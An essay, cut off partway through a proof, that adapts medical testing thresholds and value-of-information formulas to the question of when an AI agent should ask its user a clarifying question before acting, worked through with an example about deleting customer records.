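# When an AI agent should ask a clarifying question and when it should act: an analysis using medical testing thresholds

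## What choice do a doctor and an AI agent share?

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user before acting, to learn what the user wants. People rarely spell out everything in a request, so an agent often has to choose between guessing, which can do damage if the guess is wrong, and asking, which takes up time the agent is supposed to save. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a diagnostic test. The test may settle a doubtful diagnosis, but it takes time and money and can hurt the patient. Medical decision analysis, which applies the mathematics of choice under uncertainty to patient care, has had formulas for this problem since the 1970s. The same formulas can be applied to an agent's decision about whether to ask a question.

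A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an LLM agent when a developer connects it to tools that let it act, for instance by sending emails, editing files or making purchases. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two such agents working for one person. The first has to compile each day's sales into a report and needs to know which time zone to use for counting the days. The second is programming an online checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. More capable models will still face such questions. A request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers, and as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information*, a model cannot supply what only the user knows, however capable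 it is.

### The customer records

Suppose a user tells an agent to "get rid of the old customer records". The user may want the records permanently deleted, or may only want them out of the way in the archive. The user has forgotten that they are already in the archive, so an agent that does nothing satisfies the second reading. An agent that deletes the records cannot bring them back. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, includes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply, but the same request does not as clearly justify deleting the file permanently.

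The agent can delete the records, leave them where they are, or ask which of the two the user meant. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a disease can treat the patient, withhold treatment, or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, describe this choice and make it depend on how probable the doctor thinks the disease is. Testing only postpones the decision, because the doctor must still treat or withhold treatment after seeing the result. A test is therefore wasted if its result would change nothing. Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a page of the MSD Manual for doctors, advises testing only where the result will affect the patient's care, now or later. A question is likewise wasted if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does.

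To compare the options, the agent needs to measure all their consequences in one unit, such as minutes of the user's time. The figures that follow are round numbers for illustration.

- If the user wants deletion and the agent leaves the records, the user will later find them, repeat the request and check the result, which takes 10 minutes. Deleting at once saves those minutes, so the benefit B is 10.
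- If the user wants the archive and the agent deletes, the user must piece the records together from invoices and old correspondence. The harm H is 90.
- The user needs 2 minutes to read the question, answer it and get back to other work, so the cost of asking c is 2. Wang and colleagues split this cost further, into the interruption of a notification, the time spent answering and the delay to the task.
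- Users sometimes skim a question or mix up its terms. Whichever outcome the user wants, the answer is right 95% of the time.

| The doctor | The agent | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The user wants permanent deletion | |
| The patient does not have the disease | The user wants the records archived | |
| Treat | Delete the records | |
| Withhold treatment | Leave the records | |
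| Test, then treat or withhold | Ask, then delete or leave | |
| Probability of disease before the test | Probability, before any answer, that the user wants deletion | p, which varies |
| Benefit of treating a patient who has the disease | Time saved by deleting when the user wants deletion | B = 10 minutes |
| Harm of treating a patient who does not have it | Time lost by deleting when the user wants the archive | H = 90 minutes |
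| Cost and risk of the test | Cost of asking | c = 2 minutes |
| Sensitivity: chance of a positive result when the disease is present | Chance of the answer "delete" when the user wants deletion | 0.95 |
| Specificity: chance of a negative result when the disease is absent | Chance of the answer "keep" when the user wants the archive | 0.95 |
| Treatment threshold | Action threshold: the probability above which acting beats not acting when the agent cannot ask | follows from B and H |
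| Testing threshold | Lower asking threshold: the probability below which the agent should neither ask nor act | follows from all the values above |
| Test-treatment threshold | Upper asking threshold: the probability above which the agent should act without asking | follows from all the values above |

The table covers questions about what the user wants. Agents also ask for permission, and Pochampally distinguishes the two: an agent that asks which of two files the user means lacks a fact, while an agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file lacks approval, and may lack it even when it knows every fact. In the records example, one answer provides both, because a user who confirms that they want permanent deletion also authorises it. The formulas count only the value of the information, but a company that requires human approval for every deletion will want the agent to ask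 even when it is certain of the user's intent.

### Belief and stakes

Probability here means a degree of belief. In medicine it often starts from a frequency: a disease found in 2 of 10 patients has a probability of 0.2. The doctor then adjusts the figure to the patient. In Mandell's example of a patient with chest pain, a swollen and tender leg makes a blood clot in the lung more probable. The agent has fewer cases to count, because one user has made one request and meant one thing by it. A p of 0.8 expresses how strongly the agent's evidence favours deletion. A second agent that has read the company's rules on data retention may have a different p for the same request, without either agent having reasoned badly. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, make this point about robots that diagnose their own failures. They write that the probability that a diagnosis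 is correct "is a property of the agent, not of the world", so a robot with poor judgement should ask even where a better one could tell what went wrong.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Only differences between outcomes matter to the choice, so leaving the records can count as 0 whatever the user wants, which makes deletion worth +10 minutes when the user wants it and −90 when the user does not. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, with each possible intent weighted by its probability:

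expected utility of deleting = p × B − (1 − p) × H

At p = 0.8 this gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. Deletion is four times as likely as the other reading, but an agent that acts on it still loses ten minutes on average.

A doctor should also sometimes treat a patient who probably does not have the disease. Mandell assumes, for illustration, that a clot-dissolving drug lowers the death rate by 3 percentage points in patients who are having a heart attack and kills 1% of those who are not. If the probability of a heart attack is 0.4, the expected gain in survival is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points, so the doctor should give the drug. The stakes of everyday requests vary just as widely. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a person who opens the wrong kitchen cabinet with one who breaks down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Both may be equally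 unsure what the speaker meant, but a wrong guess does serious harm only in the second case.

### What the answer tells the agent

In an early primer for doctors, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) write that the value of a diagnostic test depends on its sensitivity, the ability to detect patients who have the disease, and its specificity, the ability to exclude those who do not. To work out how probable the disease is after a result, the doctor also needs the probability before the test, and combines it with the test's accuracy using Bayes' rule.

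To see how the rule works, imagine 100 requests like the one about the records, each with p = 0.8. Of the 80 users who want deletion, 76 (95%) answer "delete" and 4 answer "keep" by mistake. Of the 20 who want the archive, 19 answer "keep" and 1 answers "delete" by mistake. The agent therefore hears "delete" 77 times, and 76 of those users want deletion, so that answer raises the probability that the user wants deletion from 0.80 to about 0.99. It hears "keep" 23 times, and 4 of those users want deletion, so that answer lowers the probability to about 0.17.

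We can calculate the expected utility of asking from the same figures. The agent deletes the records if the user answers "delete" and leaves them if the user answers "keep". Over the 100 requests, 76 correct deletions gain 10 minutes each and 1 wrong deletion loses 90, for a net gain of 670 minutes, or 6.7 per request. Asking takes 2 minutes, so its expected utility is 4.7 minutes per request, compared with 0 for leaving the records and −10 for deleting them without asking.

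At other probabilities, asking the same question is worse than not asking. At p = 0.99, immediate deletion has an expected utility of 9 minutes and asking first has one of about 7.4, because the question takes 2 minutes and the mistake it guards against is unlikely. At p = 0.1, even the answer "delete" raises the probability only to about 0.68, where deletion would still lose about 22 minutes on average. The agent would leave the records whatever the user replied, so asking would waste 2 minutes.

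An accuracy of 95% in both directions is a convenient assumption. *CAPTURE* (2026), on agents that remember their users' preferences, similarly assumes that a question has a fixed cost and that the answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever label is true. Pathak and Krishna give their robots a scripted human who names the true cause of a failure 80% of the time, is no help 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. These are all modelling choices, not measurements of how reliably users answer an agent.

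An answer also differs from a test result in that a patient has or lacks a disease whatever the laboratory reports, whereas a user's intent may be less settled. *CAPTURE* defines the correct reading partly by what the user confirms, and acknowledges that this makes its assumption about answers nearly true by definition. A user who had never thought about the difference between archiving and deleting may form a preference only on reading the question, and it is then unclear what a sensitivity of 0.95 would measure. The records example avoids this problem by assuming that the user had one definite intent from the start.

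### Separate origins

In the example, leaving is best at a probability of 0.1, asking at 0.8 and deleting at 0.99. The formulas for the points where the best option changes come from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer published the threshold for treating without a test in 1975, and *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) still credits them with the optimal rule for a doctor who knows the probabilities and the patient's utilities. Their 1980 paper added the two thresholds that bound the range where testing is best. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a Microsoft scheduling assistant that did nothing, asked or acted according to the probability that the user wanted its help. By 2023 several research groups had proposed methods that have a language model ask a question when its uncertainty passes a chosen threshold.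 Dong and colleagues review those methods and object that they leave out the stakes. They instead have an agent weigh the ambiguity of the request and the severity of a wrong action against the effort that a question demands of the user. These correspond roughly to p, H and c.

These literatures developed largely separately. None of Horvitz's fourteen references is a paper on medical thresholds. Dong and colleagues test their agent on medical diagnosis, among other tasks, but take their rule from the general theory of the value of information, which measures the value of an answer by how much it improves the decision that follows. Pathak and Krishna write about diagnosis and repair, calculate the probability below which a robot should ask, and credit the same theory.

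The closest existing work is Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, on robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Derner derives the thresholds for executing, asking and refusing from a penalty for each error: 1 point for an unnecessary question, 4 for refusing a clear instruction and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. The mathematics comes from three-way decision theory, a method for sorting cases into accepted, rejected and undecided. Derner does not present the thresholds as medical ones, but derives them in the same way as medical testing thresholds, since each is the probability at which two options have the same expected penalty.

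A few papers do connect the two fields. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012), from AI research, restates the three medical thresholds and describes the model as generally applicable, though most notable for its use in medicine. *Exploring Medical Data Classification with Three-Way Decision Trees* (Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci, 2019) cites Pauker and Kassirer on doctors who hold back from a decision when the evidence is inadequate. But no published work appears to apply the medical formulas to the clarifying questions of LLM agents, so doing that means combining separate literatures. The algebra transfers easily because nothing in it is specific to disease. The inputs are less reliable, because a doctor can often look up the accuracy of a test, while an agent usually has to estimate how far to trust its reading of a request and how much harm a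 mistake would do.

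## At what probabilities is it worth asking?

In the records example, asking was the best option at p = 0.8 but not at 0.1 or 0.99. The best option changes at the values of p where two options have the same expected utility, which we find by setting their expected utilities equal and solving for p.

### Acting or not acting

Consider first an agent that cannot ask. Leaving the records has an expected utility of 0, so deleting and leaving are equally good when

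p × B − (1 − p) × H = 0

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) = H, so the action threshold, written p*, is

p* = H / (B + H)

With B = 10 and H = 90, the threshold is 0.90. The agent should delete the records if the probability that deletion is correct is above 0.90, and leave them if it is below. As odds, the threshold is H to B, or 9 to 1, because nine correct deletions that save 10 minutes each make up for one wrong deletion that loses 90 minutes.

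This is the treatment threshold from Pauker and Kassirer's *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues define its terms in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). A sick or healthy patient may be treated or not, which gives four outcomes, each with its own utility. B is the difference in utility that treatment makes for a sick patient, and H is the difference it makes for a healthy one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives illustrative losses: 95 for an untreated disease, 15 for a treated one, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for correctly doing nothing. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5/(80 + 5), or about 0.06.

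B must be net of any harm the action does even when it is right. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists among the model's assumptions that a sick patient suffers the side effects of treatment just as a healthy one does. If the user must spend 3 minutes signing a disposal log after any deletion, B falls from 10 to 7, H rises from 90 to 93, and the action threshold rises to 0.93.

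The same list includes the assumption that an effective treatment exists. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) drops that assumption and makes the threshold depend on the chance that treatment succeeds. If deletion achieved the user's purpose only four times in five, B would fall to 8 and the threshold would be 0.92, with H still at 90.

### The asking window

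An agent that asks will delete the records only if the user answers "delete". A user who wants deletion gives that answer with probability Se, the sensitivity, and the agent gains B. A user who wants the archive gives it by mistake with probability 1 − Sp, where Sp is the specificity, and the agent loses H. The agent pays c whatever the answer is:

expected utility of asking = p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − c

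At the lower asking threshold, asking is worth the same as leaving the records, which is 0. Solving for p gives

lower asking threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + c] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

At the upper asking threshold, asking is worth the same as deleting at once. Subtracting the expected utility of deleting from that of asking leaves

(1 − p) × Sp × H − p × (1 − Se) × B − c = 0

The first term is the harm that the question prevents when the user wants the archive and says so. The second is the benefit that the agent misses when a user who wants deletion answers "keep" by mistake. Solving for p gives

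upper asking threshold = [Sp × H − c] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

These are the testing and test-treatment thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1980. In the records example, the lower threshold is (4.5 + 2) / (4.5 + 9.5) = 6.5/14, or 0.46, and the upper is (85.5 − 2) / (85.5 + 0.5) = 83.5/86, or 0.97. The agent should leave the records if p is below 0.46, ask if p is between 0.46 and 0.97, and delete without asking if p is above 0.97.

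*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009), a teaching handout, reaches the same formulas by comparing expected costs instead of utilities. It uses odds, which make the lower threshold easier to understand. Asking a user who wants deletion gains 7.5 minutes on average (9.5 from correct answers, less 2 for the question). Asking a user who wants the archive loses 6.5 minutes on average (4.5 from mistaken answers, plus 2 for the question). The expected gain equals the expected loss when the odds that the user wants deletion are 6.5 to 7.5, a probability of 0.46.

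Even if asking had no downside (c = 0), the window would run only from 0.32 to 0.994. Outside it, no answer can change what the agent does. At p = 0.32, for example, the answer "delete" raises the probability to exactly 0.90, the action threshold, so at any lower p the same answer would leave it below the threshold.

Some accounts of the medical model set the thresholds only by whether a result could change the decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter, places the lower threshold at the probability that a positive result would just raise to the treatment threshold, though it adds that the cost of the test matters too. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) likewise gives formulas without a test cost, and warns that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile even between the two thresholds. In the example,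 at p = 0.4 the answer "delete" would change the agent's action, but asking still loses 0.9 minutes on average.

### How much a question can be worth

The net value of asking is greatest at the action threshold. In the example, it is 6.1 minutes at p = 0.90. Below the threshold, an agent that doesn't ask leaves the records alone, so asking helps if the user wants them deleted, which becomes more likely as p rises. Above the threshold, an agent that doesn't ask deletes the records, so asking helps if the user wants to keep them, which becomes less likely as p rises.

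To find the greatest value that a question can have, before its cost, we set p equal to p* in the expression for asking and leave out c. At the action threshold p* × B equals (1 − p*) × H, so the expression reduces to

greatest value of the answer = (Se + Sp − 1) × B × H / (B + H)

This comes to 0.9 × 900/100 = 8.1 minutes. If a question takes more time than that, the agent should not ask it at any value of p. As c rises to 8.1, the two asking thresholds converge at 0.90. The factor Se + Sp − 1 measures how informative the answer is. It is 1 for a user who never makes a mistake and 0 for one who answers at random.

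The value of asking rises by 0.14 minutes for each percentage point of p up to the action threshold, then falls by 0.86 minutes for each point above it. This is why the window extends much further below 0.90 than above it, and why the agent gains little by asking when it is most uncertain. At p = 0.5, the net value of asking is only half a minute, because even a "delete" answer leaves some risk of a 90-minute mistake.

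*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces part of this algebra to an 1884 paper by Peirce on tornado forecasts, which predates the medical model. Peirce gave the average profit from a forecast as p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H. He did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast, so his formula covers only the lower part of the window.

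If users never made mistakes, the formulas would be much simpler:

asking window with perfect answers = from c/B to 1 − c/H

In the example, asking is worthwhile when the probability of deletion is between 0.20 and 0.98. The lower limit is 0.20 because a question that takes 2 minutes and might save 10 is worthwhile if the chance of deletion is at least one in five. The upper limit is 0.98 because spending 2 minutes to prevent a 90-minute loss is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is at least one in 45.

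Imperfect answers raise the lower threshold from 0.20 to 0.46 but barely change the upper one. Nearly all of the rise comes from users who want the archive but answer "delete", because each such mistake wastes 90 minutes, while a mistaken "keep" wastes only 10. A designer could word the question so that a careless reply counts as "keep". If this lowered the sensitivity to 0.90 and raised the specificity to 0.99, the window would run from 0.29 to 0.97. The agent would gain from asking in many more cases, even though it would misunderstand users who want deletion twice as often.

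### Changing the stakes

The harm of a wrong deletion depends on how easily someone can reverse it. Suppose the company keeps a backup and can restore the records in 10 minutes. Or suppose the records contain signed agreements that the user would have to renegotiate, which takes 990 minutes. The other values stay the same.

| Harm H of a wrong deletion | Action threshold | Asking window | Highest cost at which a question can pay |
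|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (easy to undo) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 4.5 minutes |
| 90 minutes (original example) | 0.90 | 0.46 to 0.97 | 8.1 minutes |
| 990 minutes (irreversible) | 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.997 | 8.9 minutes |

When deletion is easy to undo, the agent should act on much weaker evidence, and at p = 0.8 it should delete without asking. B and H are equal here, and for this case *CAPTURE* proves that the agent should ask when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from asking, as a fraction of the loss from a mistake, plus the error rate of the answer. The 2-minute question contributes 0.2 and the error rate 0.05, so the agent should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. This matches the earlier window because the rule is the 1980 formula with equal stakes and equal error rates.

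In the irreversible case, an agent at p = 0.8 should neither delete the records nor ask this question. Because one answer in twenty is wrong, a "delete" answer would raise the probability only to 0.987, which is below the action threshold of 0.99. The agent would therefore have to leave the records whatever the user said. A more reliable question may well be worth asking.

Suppose the agent can instead show the user a list of the files, explain that deletion is permanent and ask for written confirmation. This takes 4 minutes of the user's time, and the answer is right 99% of the time. At p = 0.8, this careful question has an expected utility of 1.9 minutes, compared with −4.3 for the quick one. Böttcher and Felder give a formula for the probability at which one test becomes better than another. By this formula, the agent should leave the records alone below 0.70, ask the careful question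 from 0.70 to 0.96, and ask the quick one from 0.96 to 0.997. Once deletion is very likely to be right, the careful question's extra accuracy no longer justifies 2 more minutes. An agent could also ask both questions, one after the other, and the order would affect how much time it should expect them to take.

With the original harm of 90 minutes, the careful question is better than the quick one only at probabilities between 0.45 and 0.50. At p = 0.8, its expected utility is 3.7 minutes, compared with 4.7 for the quick question. The value of reliability depends on the stakes, so an agent that asked for written confirmation before every small change would waste its user's time.

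The formulas also work only if H is finite. As H grows, the action threshold approaches 1, and so does the lower asking threshold for any question that users sometimes answer wrongly. A designer who treats a loss as infinitely bad therefore forbids the action, because no fallible confirmation could justify it.

### Which stakes make a question worthwhile?

If an agent has a fairly good estimate of p but only a rough idea of the harm, H, it can hold p fixed and calculate the range of H in which the question is worthwhile. At p = 0.8, with B = 10 and c = 2, the range is 12.6 to 560 minutes. If H is below 12.6 minutes, the agent should delete the records and let the user correct any mistake. If H is above 560 minutes, the agent should keep the records or find a more reliable question.

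Böttcher and Felder derive a general formula for this second kind of range. They express the stakes as the ratio H / (B + H), which equals the action threshold, and find the lowest and highest ratios at which a test is worth using for a patient with a given probability of disease. Their equation implies that this interval narrows as the test becomes more costly or harmful, because the lower limit rises and the upper one falls. At p = 0.8, a question that takes no time is worthwhile for any H between 2.1 and 760 minutes, a 2-minute question between 12.6 and 560, and a 4-minute question between 23 and 360. The paper says that the interval widens, but this appears to be a slip, since it correctly says that the window on the probability axis shrinks as the cost of the test rises.

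### Where B and H come from

Time is a convenient unit for the records, but many harms are not losses of time. The Use of Diagnostic Tests chapter allows money, life expectancy or a measure of the patient's preferences, provided that benefit and harm are in the same unit. A time trade-off can convert a preference into such a unit by asking how much of one good a person would give up for another. In the chapter's example, a patient with chronic pancreatitis considers 20 years of life in pain equivalent to 12 years without it. An agent's designer could ask users how many hours they would work to avoid losing a set of records.

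Another method is to ask people for their threshold and infer the ratio of benefit to harm from it. According to the same chapter, many physicians say they would start anticoagulant drugs at a chance of a clot in the lung as low as 5 to 10% if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. That implies a benefit 9 to 19 times the harm. But stated thresholds can differ greatly from calculated ones. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report intuitive thresholds of 20 to 50% and calculated ones of 2 to 3%.

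*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make the weighing explicit. Ninety-five postgraduate students, most of them doctors, worked in seven groups. Each group listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, and discussed how much each one mattered. Every student then divided 100 points among the harms, and the share that went to acting wrongly was that student's threshold. For starting treatment against drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups' averages were slightly over 50%. For switching patients to a second-line HIV treatment, one group arrived at 24% and another at 46%, which fell to 42% when the students repeated the exercise. The participants found the results acceptable, but groups considering the same decision could still disagree substantially.

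If the records' owner gave 90 points to a wrong deletion and 10 to a wrong failure to delete, this method would produce the action threshold of 0.90. But the points set only the ratio of H to B, and the asking window also depends on how c compares with H and B. To find the window, someone would have to score the interruption on the same scale.

Gouvernet and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are hard to measure, but note that the 1975 paper described its model as usable with inexact values. A doctor can vary the estimates and see whether the advice changes. In the records example, asking is the best option whenever p is between 0.60 and 0.94 and H is between 45 and 180 minutes, so an agent in that range needs only a rough estimate of the harm.

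### Counting the same risk twice

Djulbegovic and colleagues revised the model in 2018 because users of the formula were defining the disease incorrectly. Their example is rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, given to patients who have already had one. In a trial lasting 6 to 12 months, clots returned in 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. The drug caused major bleeding in an additional 4.8% of patients. If "disease" means having another clot, and patients consider a clot and a major bleed equally bad, the treatment threshold is 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%, which is more certainty than almost any doctor would require.

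The calculation counts the chance of another clot twice, once as the probability that the doctor compares with the threshold and again as the 7.1% in the benefit of treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the disease as a tendency to form clots, which these patients certainly have. The doctor then compares the risk of recurrence without treatment with a threshold of 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%.

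A designer could make a similar mistake with an agent by setting H to the average loss across all deletions instead of the loss from a deletion known to be unwanted. Suppose that, in past logs, one deletion in five was unwanted and each unwanted deletion wasted 90 minutes. The average loss per deletion is then 18 minutes. That figure already includes the chance of being wrong, which the formula applies again through p. If the designer enters 18 as H, the action threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.64, and an agent that cannot ask will delete the records at p = 0.8, even though doing so loses 10 minutes on average.

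The revision also limits where the testing formulas apply. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that if the disease is certain and only its consequences are in doubt, the sensitivity and specificity of a diagnostic test should play no part in the decision. Similarly, an agent may know that its user wants the records deleted but not whether another program depends on them. Asking what the user wants would not help, but checking the other program might.

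They also include the values of the person who bears the consequences. In surveys they cite, most patients consider a major bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider these figures consistent with clinical guidelines, but the comparison is loose because the guidelines class a recurrence risk of 3% as low, 15% as intermediate and 30% as high, and those risks cover five years. The case for using the patient's own values does not depend on that match. For an agent, using each person's own values means that two users with identical records can have different thresholds. If one of them minds losing data twice as much as the original example assumes, H is 180 and the asking window runs from 0.59 to 0.99.

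### Horvitz's scheduling assistant

LookOut, the scheduling assistant that Horvitz described in 1999, worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough for LookOut to act without asking, it opened the calendar or drafted the appointment.

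Horvitz starts from the same four outcomes as the medical model and finds the probability, which he also calls p*, at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. He then adds two utilities for opening a dialogue, one for when the user has the goal in question and one for when they don't. On a graph of expected utility against probability, each of the three options is a straight line. The dialogue line crosses the inaction line at one threshold and the action line at another. Horvitz shows these two thresholds only on the graph, without a formula or numbers.

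Horvitz's thresholds agree with the medical ones. In the records example, the dialogue utilities are the average results of asking from Kohn's derivation, +7.5 minutes if the user wants deletion and −6.5 if the user wants the archive. A line between those values crosses the line for leaving the records at a probability of 0.46 and the line for deleting them at 0.97. Horvitz's model is more general in one respect, because the two utilities can include anything that happens in the dialogue, such as a user's annoyance at an irrelevant question.

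The drawback is that the accuracy of the answer is built into those utilities. If the harm of a wrong deletion rises from 90 to 990 minutes, the utility of asking a user who wants the archive falls from −6.5 to −51.5, because a mistaken "delete" does more damage. A designer who updated the utility of acting but not the utility of asking would keep the lower threshold at 0.46. The agent would then ask at p = 0.5 and delete if told to, which loses 22 minutes on average. The medical formulas adjust for the greater harm automatically.

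Horvitz's graph also assumes that a dialogue is sometimes the best option. He explains that asking is typically better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted action taken at once, but a question can meet both conditions and still never be worth asking. For asking to be the best option at some probability, the dialogue line must also pass above the point where the other two lines cross. If the question about the records took 9 minutes, asking would still be far better than a wrong deletion and somewhat worse than a correct one, but it would exceed the 8.1-minute limit and there would be no asking window.

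LookOut's thresholds can change with the situation. The threshold for action rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the assistant fails to help. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice to four options: staying silent, asking, offering help that the user can reject, and acting. It uses a graph of crossing values only for a single decision among options whose order is fixed beforehand.

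### What a fixed cutoff assumes

Users of LookOut could enter their own utilities or simply choose the two thresholds. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies a model of expected utility. Rearranging the formula for the action threshold reveals what the choice implies:

H / B = p* / (1 − p*)

A rule that an agent should act when it is at least 80% confident, and otherwise do nothing, implies that a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins et al., 2024) interprets medical cutoffs in the same way. For a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, a common cutoff for advanced surgery is 10%, which implies that operating on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as unnecessary surgery does harm. Clinicians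 from different countries proposed cutoffs from 5% to 40%, which correspond to benefit-to-harm ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

No single ratio suits all of an agent's tasks. An agent that uses an 80% cutoff and can't ask would leave the records alone at p = 0.7 even when deletion is easy to undo, and miss an average gain of 4 minutes. At p = 0.85 it would delete them even when the loss is irreversible, and lose 140 minutes on average. This helps explain why Dong and colleagues find that confidence thresholds for LLM agents need tuning for each task.

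If the agent instead asks whenever its confidence is below 80%, the cutoff is an upper asking threshold. With B, c and the accuracy of the answer as in the records example, this threshold is correct only if H is 12.6 minutes, about 1.3 times B. The agent also has no lower threshold, so it would ask even about an action that its user almost certainly does not want. At these stakes, a question is worthwhile only if the agent's confidence is above 0.26.

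A confidence cutoff also doesn't account for how good the answer will be. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that can hand a case to an expert. Such a system should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the loss from making the query, so the right choice depends on how well the expert would handle that case. Plausible threshold rules can therefore be suboptimal even for a single decision, and the paper adds that using them over a series of decisions needs further justification. The asking window has the same limitation when users answer some questions less reliably than others. If only 80% of answers about the records were right, the window would run from 0.77 to 0.95, and an agent at p = 0.6 should no longer ask.

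## What is an answer worth when there are many possible intents?

The asking window compares one reading of a request with its opposite, but a request can have many readings that call for different actions. A user who asks the agent to "get rid of the old customer records" might mean that it should remove the names and addresses but keep the sales figures, which gives the agent a third option. The table gives the minutes each action gains or loses compared with leaving the records alone.

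| What the user wants | Probability | Delete | Strip | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Personal details removed | 0.3 | −90 | 10 | 0 |
| Records kept whole in the archive | 0.1 | −90 | −40 | 0 |

Stripping the names from the records gains 4 minutes if the user wants the records deleted, because it does part of the job. It loses 40 minutes if the user wants them kept intact, because someone must put the names back. Weighted by the probability of each intent, the average gain is −30 minutes for deleting the records, 1.4 for stripping the names and 0 for leaving the records alone. An agent that cannot ask should therefore strip the names, even though deletion is the most likely intent.

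### The general definition

Dong and colleagues write θ for an intent, b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the utility of action a when the user's intent is θ. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

V(b) = maximum over actions a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

After an answer y, the agent has new probabilities, b_y, and may prefer a different action. It does not know beforehand which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible answers:

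expected value after an answer = Σ P(y) × V(b_y)

value of information = expected value after an answer − V(b)

The agent should ask if the value of information is greater than the cost of asking, c. If the agent offers the user all three outcomes and the user always picks the right one, the agent gains 10 minutes in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 9 minutes. Acting now gains an average of 1.4 minutes, so the answer is worth 7.6 minutes.

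These ideas come from the decision analysis of the 1960s, in which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two definitions of the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in 1961, used the increase in expected utility, while Howard, a few years later, used the most that a person should pay for the information. The two amounts can differ if the person is averse to risk. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) states that the cost of the information can simply be subtracted if adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the value of the whole gamble by that amount. This condition holds when utility is counted in minutes, but it may fail for a user with a deadline, to whom 2 minutes matter more after a long delay than before one.

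### Perfect and imperfect answers

Perfect information is always correct. Gross compares its source to a clairvoyant in *ECE 307*, a university course on engineering decisions. No question about the user's intent can be worth more than perfect information about it. An agent can therefore calculate the value of perfect information first, and if that is less than the burden of asking, it doesn't need to think of a question.

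The value of perfect information equals the expected regret of acting now, the average amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one. An agent that strips the records falls 6 minutes short if the user wants them deleted and 40 minutes short if the user wants them left whole, so its expected regret is 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 minutes. Tsvilodub and colleagues propose that people, too, ask for clarification when their expected regret is large.

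Real answers are usually worth less. If the user picks the wrong outcome 5% of the time, with each wrong choice equally likely, the value of the three-way question falls from 7.6 to 6.2 minutes. An answer can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose the agent asks only whether the user wants everything deleted. After a "yes", it deletes the records and gains 10 minutes. After a "no", stripping the records would lose 2.5 minutes on average, so the agent leaves them alone. The expected value is 6 minutes, so the answer is worth 4.6 minutes.

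### Why a free answer cannot hurt

For a single decision-maker, free information never has a negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof has three steps:

1. The probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, average out to the current probabilities. The expected utility of any fixed action, averaged over the answers, is therefore the same as its expected utility now.
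2. After each answer, the agent takes the action that is best at that point, which is at least as good as any action fixed in advance.
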